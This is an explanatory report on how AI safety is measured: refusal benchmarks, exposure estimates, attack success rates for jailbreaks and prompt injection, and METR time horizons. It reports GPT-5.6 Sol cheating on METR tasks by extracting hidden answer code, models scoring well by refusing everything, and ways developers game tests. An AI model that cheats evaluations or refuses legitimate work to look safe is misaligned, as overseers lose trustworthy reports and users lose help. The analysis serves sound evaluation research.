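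The sample limits how far these findings generalize. It contained 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one company share training methods, so they are not independent. The newest models date from late 2025. The strict cut-off treats slightly harmful and very harmful answers the same, and any bias in the two judges carries over into the results. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring. The leaderboard may not supply much newer data, since Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* announces that the software behind it entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

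### From refusal rates to exposure

Even if a score measured a single trait, it would not measure how often users receive harmful answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on the share of passes and fails. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those came with a principled reason for the scale. The review also classed 81 per cent as testing only known risks, for example with a fixed list of prompts that had already worked against other models. Only two benchmarks searched for unanticipated risks. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

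They propose converting a refusal rate into an estimate of exposure:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. A model that refuses 90 per cent of requests in a common category may produce far more harmful answers than one that refuses 50 per cent in a rare category. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, only to illustrate the method. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on company policies and regulations, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions.

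Yu and colleagues' results for violence and sexual content, two of the four they report, do not follow from the formula. The last column shows all four results recalculated from the refusal rates and prevalences in the same table.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result, per 100,000 queries | Recomputed, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
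| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

An appendix to the review reverses the last two refusal rates, giving 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. The formula then yields 120 for violence and 1,150 for sexual content, so the rates in the main table are probably swapped. In both versions, sexual content has by far the highest exposure, several hundred times that of self-harm, although the refusal rates look broadly similar.

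The calculation assumes that the model refuses ordinary users' prompts as often as the benchmark's, which may be more or less obviously harmful. Yu and colleagues also concede that WildChat is not a representative sample. Exposure doesn't measure severity either. Self-harm comes last in the table, but one bad answer about it could contribute to a death.

In a second example, Yu and colleagues add severity and use recent models. They tested responses to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios and combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each service. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the chosen standard of care in 12.5 per cent of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation uses a 59 per cent share of use for ChatGPT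 and 3 per cent for Claude. The burden is a rough index based on assumed rates of use, and Yu and colleagues do not present it as a count of injured teenagers. It is useful for identifying where a fault would affect the most people, but a developer could improve it much only by fixing the fault or having fewer users.

### Refusing too much and learning the test

The simplest way to game a refusal score is to refuse everything. A model that does this gets full marks on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, but it is useless. XSTest is designed to detect this problem by including harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Docker process (stop a computer program), and deducting marks when a model refuses them.

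HELM Safety gives little weight to false refusals. A model that refused everything would score about 1 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and HarmBench. XSTest, which checks for false refusals, makes up a fifth of the average, so even a score of zero on it would lower the average by only 0.2. Reporting the false refusal rate beside the safety score would show the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

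*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports how always answering "unsafe" would score on R-Judge, a test in which a model labels records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The test uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent. If a share p of the cases is unsafe, this strategy catches all of them and a share p of its warnings is correct, which gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). A score of 0.690 implies that about 53 per cent of the cases are unsafe. R-Judge tests labelling, not refusal, but any scoring that rewards caution more than accuracy creates the same incentive to be overcautious.

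A high refusal score may also come from software around the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores of 1.00, entirely because the companies' moderation filters blocked every attack prompt before the models could process it. These filters protect people who use the services with them on, but the scores don't measure how the models would respond without them. Because the benchmark always gives full marks for a refusal, it also can't measure how many legitimate requests the filters would block.

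Developers can also raise the score by training a model on the benchmark's own prompts, which teaches it to refuse those requests without making it more cautious in general. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's 510 requests for development and forbid developers to tune on the other 410 or on requests with the same meaning. But the prompts are public, so the rule depends largely on developers' honesty.

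Testing models on new prompts can partly check whether they were tuned to a benchmark's old ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* updates the prompts of AIR-Bench 2024, and scores on the new English prompts were 0.06 lower on average across 14 models. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19. Tuning to the old prompts could explain these drops, but the new prompts could also be harder to refuse. The drops were largest among models that already complied most often, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

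Rewording a request can affect a model's score more than switching to a different request. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench requests with added text designed to defeat refusals, and scores were on average 25.9 per cent lower than on the plain requests. A model's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can obtain from it.

### Safetywashing

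Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, report a better score on a "safety" benchmark and claim credit for safety work it had not done.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on capability tests covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They gave each model one capability score, using the weighted combination of test results that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 70 per cent of the variation. They then correlated the capability score with each safety score across the models. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

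Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On BBQ, accuracy correlated with capability at 0.77 for questions where the text supplies the answer, and at −0.37 for questions where it does not and the correct response is that the answer is unknown. HELM Safety counts BBQ accuracy towards its average, so part of that average may reflect capability.

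More capable models did not refuse more often under attack. With three kinds of attack on HarmBench, the correlations between capability and safety were −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43, so more capable models did slightly worse, if anything. Correlations of this size among so few models are hard to distinguish from zero. Capability made little difference partly because HarmBench counts a model's failed attempt at a harmful task as compliance. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and resistance to attack within model families. The exception was copyright, where the largest models did worse, perhaps because smaller ones could not reproduce the texts.

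A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability, because users benefit if more capable models make fewer false statements. Ren and colleagues object to counting that benefit as a result of safety research, because it would have come with the next larger model anyway. They also warn that a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability, not that it measures safety well.

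Later papers have repeated the concern more often than they have repeated the analysis. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites the concern as a reason to measure what users can do with a model, but adds no new correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools when completing tasks, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. This agrees with the earlier finding that measures of what a model tends to do are less correlated with capability than measures of what it knows.

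*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows that correlations between safety benchmarks can depend heavily on which models are included. Among seven models, those that did better on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which measures whether AI agents comply with harmful requests (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. After adjusting for general knowledge, the strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and a set of prompts designed to defeat refusals (0.72 across 19 models). Both tests count compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement supports using either as a measure of refusal, but it is not evidence that a high scorer is safe in other respects.

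## Attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attacker got a response that a judge counted as compliance. Refusal benchmarks mostly use plain requests, whereas these tests use attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to grant a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Developers want a low rate for their models, while researchers who publish a new attack want a high one.

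Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because most published rates count goals achieved rather than attacks that worked. The two counts can differ greatly. In a 2025 competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, or in 3.4 per cent of attempts (Gray Swan, 2025). Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes what appears to be the same competition and reports an attack success rate of 100 per cent, along with one violation in every 25 chats. Both of his figures can be true only if the 100 per cent is the share of agents that somebody broke at least once.

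### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a threat model with three parts. The first is a distribution of harmful goals, such as all the harmful requests that users send to a particular service. The second is the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows about the model and how many attempts are allowed. The third is a true success criterion for whether a response is undesirable. For a company's usage policy, this could be an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks the policy.

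Together these parts define the estimand, the quantity that testers want to know, which is the probability *a* that an attack on a goal drawn from the distribution meets the true criterion. Nobody can observe *a* directly, so testers write a finite list of requests to stand in for the distribution and use a judge (a person, a program or another model) to approximate the criterion. The attack success rate is the resulting estimate of *a*.

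Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if their estimands (the quantities they are meant to measure) are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that does not show the new drug is better, however many patients take part.

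The same model can have different attack success rates depending on how many attempts the attacker gets, which requests the test includes, who judges the responses, and which configuration of the model the testers attack.

### The number of attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is

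1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, researchers reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for its rival. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that the researchers had collected 392 responses per request for their own method and let a scoring program pick the most promising, but had collected only one response per request for the rival. The two rates therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them does not show which method is more effective. Giving the rival 392 attempts as well would have made the test fairer.

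Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition succeeds without any jailbreak method. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The requests came from a study that tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request. On the same model, the best of those methods reached 0.88 and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a new attack should beat plain repetition before it is called effective.

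Some researchers measure how dependable an attack is by counting a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this definition. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that all K attempts succeed is p^K, which falls as K increases. With p at 50 per cent and five attempts, this definition gives 3 per cent, while the usual one, which requires at least one success, gives 97 per cent. The usual definition better describes an attacker who needs only one answer.

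The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is rarely true. Consider three models that each comply with 5 per cent of single attempts. If every request has the same 5 per cent chance, an attacker succeeds on 54 per cent of requests within 15 attempts. If one request in 20 always works and the others never do, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Between these extremes, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here u and v. The expected rate within N attempts is then

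1 − B(u, v + N) / B(u, v)

where B is the beta function. With u = 0.5 and v = 9.5, the average chance is again 5 per cent, and the rate within 15 attempts is 38 per cent. Testers can estimate u and v from a few attempts per request and use them to predict the rate for a much larger number.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's attack success rates in a Gray Swan test as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The results fit much better if 63 per cent of the goals have a 7.5 per cent chance per attempt and the rest have none, which gives 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent. Other patterns might fit the three figures equally well, but a single per-attempt rate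 clearly does not fit them.

### The requests and the judge

Even when attackers get the same number of attempts, the test requests may not match the goals they are meant to represent. The study of 17 jailbreak methods drew its 160 requests from categories in companies' usage policies, and the models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them without any attack. These rates may partly reflect requests that the policies allow. One "harmful" request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. The jailbreak study had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

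Categories are also hard to compare because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may look weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult content requests were easier to get past it. The comparison would be fair if both sets sampled what users actually ask, since the rates would then measure how often the model complies in real use.

The judge introduces errors of its own. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. A fraction *a* of attacks really succeed, and the judge counts TPR × *a* of them. It also counts FPR × (1 − *a*) from the attacks that failed. For single attempts, the expected attack success rate is therefore

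TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, with *a* = 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. The expected rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The implied error rates explain why:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
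| Judge's accuracy | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more real successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B, so system B looks considerably less safe even though attacks succeed equally often against both. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem. If testers know the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on each system, they can recover the true success rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 for both systems.

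The judge's false positives matter most for secure models. If 1 per cent of attacks succeed and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the expected measured success rate is 5.9 per cent, nearly six times the true rate, and most of the recorded successes are the judge's mistakes.

Published attack success rates contain judging errors large enough to reverse a ranking of models. In one jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24 per cent against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64 and 36 per cent. The study's judges also often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Jailbreak studies seldom report a judge's accuracy separately for each model, so readers usually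 cannot correct for these errors.

### The configuration tested

An attack success rate applies to a model in a particular configuration after a given number of attempts, so one figure alone can make the model look secure or badly exposed. The same model may run with or without additional filters, and may have access to a code editor, a browser or a whole desktop. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

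Results for Claude Opus 5 vary less, but they still depend on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's software, and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts on a more general Gray Swan test. The true rate in the browser could still be above zero. If each scenario were a single independent trial, a true rate of 2 per cent would produce no successes in 129 trials about 7 per cent of the time.

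Developers also choose which configurations to report. VentureBeat compared documents available in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic published prompt-injection results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing). OpenAI published them for one, using known attacks, and Google published none. Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks. These disclosures cannot be used to rank the four companies because no two of them measured the same thing.

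### Gray Swan's prompt-injection results

An outside tester can remove some of these differences by running the same procedure on every model. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, does this for 17 measures, including prompt injection and cheating on tests. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, came last at 94.3 per cent. Fakti reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

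Solving the formula for repeated attempts for p converts these results to per-attempt rates:

p = 1 − (1 − rate)^(1/15)

This gives a per-attempt success rate of about 0.16 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 17 per cent for Nemotron. Nemotron's rate is roughly 112 times Gemini's per attempt, but 41 times Gemini's within 15 attempts. Neither ratio is more correct, and if the formula held, both models' rates would approach 100 per cent with enough attempts.

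The conversion assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of the attack and scenario, and that one failure does not make the next more likely. The tracker's attempts probably do not have equal chances, since UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes them as 15 different attacks. If one attack always worked and the other 14 never did, the rate would be 100 per cent, although the average attack would succeed less than 7 per cent of the time.

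An earlier Gray Swan test gives a rough idea of the resulting error, because its single-attempt and 15-attempt rates are both public. The Claude figures below come from TechFeed, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). The last two columns use the formula to estimate each rate from the other.

| Model | Measured, one attempt | Measured, within 15 | Predicted within 15 from one attempt | Inferred per attempt from 15 |
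|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 0.38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% | 1.5% |

In all three cases the formula overestimates the success rate within 15 attempts, so working backwards from that rate underestimates the rate per attempt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the inferred rate is about half the measured one. The tracker's per-attempt rates of 0.16 and 17 per cent are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

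Errors by the judge could have the opposite effect, because repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model resists every attack, but the judge wrongly records a success in 0.16 per cent of attempts. Within 15 attempts the model would score about 2.3 per cent, which matches the best result on the tracker. The two Gemini models, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, are therefore too close to rank without knowing the judge's error rate and the number of scenarios. No plausible error of this kind would explain the gap between either of them and Nemotron.

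The tracker's independence is an advantage. Anthropic helped develop the earlier test and published the results in which its own model came first, whereas Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model had the worst prompt-injection result.

A shared procedure still tests only the attacks it includes, and attackers adapt. TechFeed notes that the earlier test, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, replaced one that Claude models had nearly saturated. Gray Swan finds new attacks through public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model. That competition also used a stricter success criterion, since attackers had to hijack the agent and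 keep the user from noticing. Its success rates would have been higher if hijacking alone had counted.

### Attack success rates as safety criteria

A developer could turn attack success rate into a safety criterion by promising not to release a model whose rate exceeds some limit. xAI, the developer of Grok, adopted a similar criterion in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that the company committed to keeping its models' answer rate on restricted biology and chemistry questions below 1 in 20 on an internal benchmark. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) separately committed the company to testing resistance to jailbreaks, and allowed its models to answer such questions for vetted users.

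A limit of 1 in 20 does not specify how many times a user may ask. One model just under the limit could refuse 19 questions in 20 however often a user repeats them. Another could have nearly a 5 per cent chance of answering any question on each attempt, so a user who asked the same question 15 times would get an answer more often than not. These models pose very different risks, but a criterion based on one attempt per question does not distinguish between them.

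xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, is less specific than the company's earlier rules. It calls for tests against public and non-public jailbreaks, and allows release only if the company finds the risks acceptable. Its rules for accepting risk set no numerical limit on the attack success rate, and xAI makes the final decision by weighing the evidence as a whole. The company can therefore allow for a judge that scores answers poorly or an unrepresentative list of questions, but outsiders can no longer check a reported rate against a published limit.

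Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* proposes criteria based on changes and differences in attack success rates. An organisation would hold back a deployment if results worsened for the three leading attack procedures or content types, and would review by hand any model whose rates under two testing regimes differed by more than 15 percentage points. Looking for changes avoids having to decide which absolute rate is safe, and a judge's constant errors partly cancel out. However, a model that was already easy to attack could pass if it got no worse.

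Any criterion based on attack success rates gives developers a reason to choose a favourable test. They can train on the test's own attacks or rely on filters, as they can with refusal scores, and they can also lower the rate by allowing only one attempt. Fixing the number of attempts, the requests, the judge and the configuration in advance leaves less room for this, but developers can still train on known attacks unless an outside tester keeps some of them secret.

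*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each of them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This measures the attacker's effort directly, whereas a success rate omits the cost of each attempt. At the per-attempt rates inferred from the Gray Swan tracker, an attacker would need about 645 attempts on average to compromise Gemini 4 Argon and 6 to compromise Nemotron. Needing 645 attempts is a small obstacle if software can make them for almost nothing, but a large one if the provider closes the attacker's account after ten.

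## Capability measured in hours of human work

A model that complies with a harmful request is more dangerous if it can also carry out long and difficult work. The best-known measure of that ability is the time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

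*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a suite of self-contained tasks that a program can score. The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. In one, listed at 56 minutes, the solver writes a script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from examples. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

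METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts at the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successes after one hour and after four hours would give a length of two hours. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher or expert estimates one.

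In the original study, the model attempted each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR set the pass mark at human performance. It then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To find the confidence interval, it redraws the families, tasks and runs at random many times and refits the curve each time.

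Stewart and colleagues used the same kind of curve to analyse refusals, but they estimated each item's difficulty from the models' answers. METR uses the logarithm of the time a task takes people as its difficulty. This makes the result easy to interpret but dependent on whether tasks that take people longer are harder for models.

### What the choice of success rate does

On the original suite, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. These two values determine the slope. At 80 per cent, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the exponent in the formula must equal ln 4:

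β = ln 4 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by e^0.41, or about 1.5. The same curve also gives the task length that corresponds to any other success rate.

| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
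| 20% | 52 hours |

The values at both ends of the curve depend more on its shape than on data. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) says the present suite cannot measure a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with errors in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. If faulty tasks limited every model's score to 98 per cent, every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

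The 80 per cent and 50 per cent horizons both come from a single curve, with two adjustable numbers, fitted to all the results. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon. METR (2026), in a note on modelling assumptions, shows the reverse effect with Claude Opus 4.6. When its researcher changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but the 50 per cent horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve and so raised the 50 per cent horizon.

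Critics such as Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, object to judging a model by tasks that it gets right only half the time. METR agrees that a model's time horizon does not mean people can hand over every task up to that length, since some work is worth automating only at 98 per cent reliability or more. It defends the 50 per cent level on the grounds that the trend hardly depends on it. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207.

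The low success threshold is easier to defend in a safety test than in a buyer's guide, because a malicious user can try again. But retries help less when failures cluster on particular tasks, as with repeated attacks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mainly help with the mixed third.

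### Curve fitting, long tasks and cheating

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50 per cent horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. The corrected 50 per cent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Across other reasonable curves, that model's 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of two. The curve that best predicted results on unseen task families used one slope for all models, whereas METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each.

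The shortage of long tasks matters more, because METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes to locate a horizon. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the top of its confidence interval fell from 1,268 to 729 minutes. Within weeks, METR described the new suite as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

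With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move the horizon considerably. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public. Leaving them out cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects the small number of tasks. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* notes that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

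Changing the suite also changed the trend. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. Costa compared seven models measured on both suites and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95 per cent interval 1.021 to 1.390). When the horizon doubles on the old suite, it therefore grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a chart that joins old values to new ones can show faster progress than either suite would alone.

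The largest difference came from a scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows how many more times the horizon would have to double to reach 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues treat as one month of work.

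| How METR scores runs with cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval | Doublings left to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | None |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. At 131 days per doubling, the one-month mark would be about 17 months away, about five months away or already in the past, depending on which of the three is used.

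For a forecast, 11.3 hours is the least bad choice because METR applies the same standard method to other models, and a trend needs a consistent method. The trend will still be too low if newer models cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly.

A safety decision needs a figure that is unlikely to be too low. The standard method doesn't provide one, because it counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, even though the model might have been able to do the task properly. A model can therefore look less capable, and so safer, because it cheats more. The value above 270 hours is the cautious one, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so in practice it means only that the suite found no upper limit. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated suits neither purpose well. It left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and it would overstate the horizon if the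 model cheated mainly where it was stuck.

### The horizon in safety judgements

METR has used the horizon to judge whether a model could automate AI research or copy itself and operate outside human control. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose either risk. The estimate fitted the existing trend, and METR knew of no change in the model's design or training that would alter the risk, so it judged the new model to be a low-risk improvement too.

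This reasoning depends on a horizon precise enough to show that a model is on trend, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not precise enough. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, but it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence for this conclusion because the test was supposed to detect a model that broke sharply from it.

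OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its later study of AI research at Anthropic, METR used a capability index and employees' estimates, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

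### How good the human times are

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. Across the whole suite, 29 per cent of tasks have a time from an expert, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Some estimates look plainly wrong. A contributor to the suite complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data list the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

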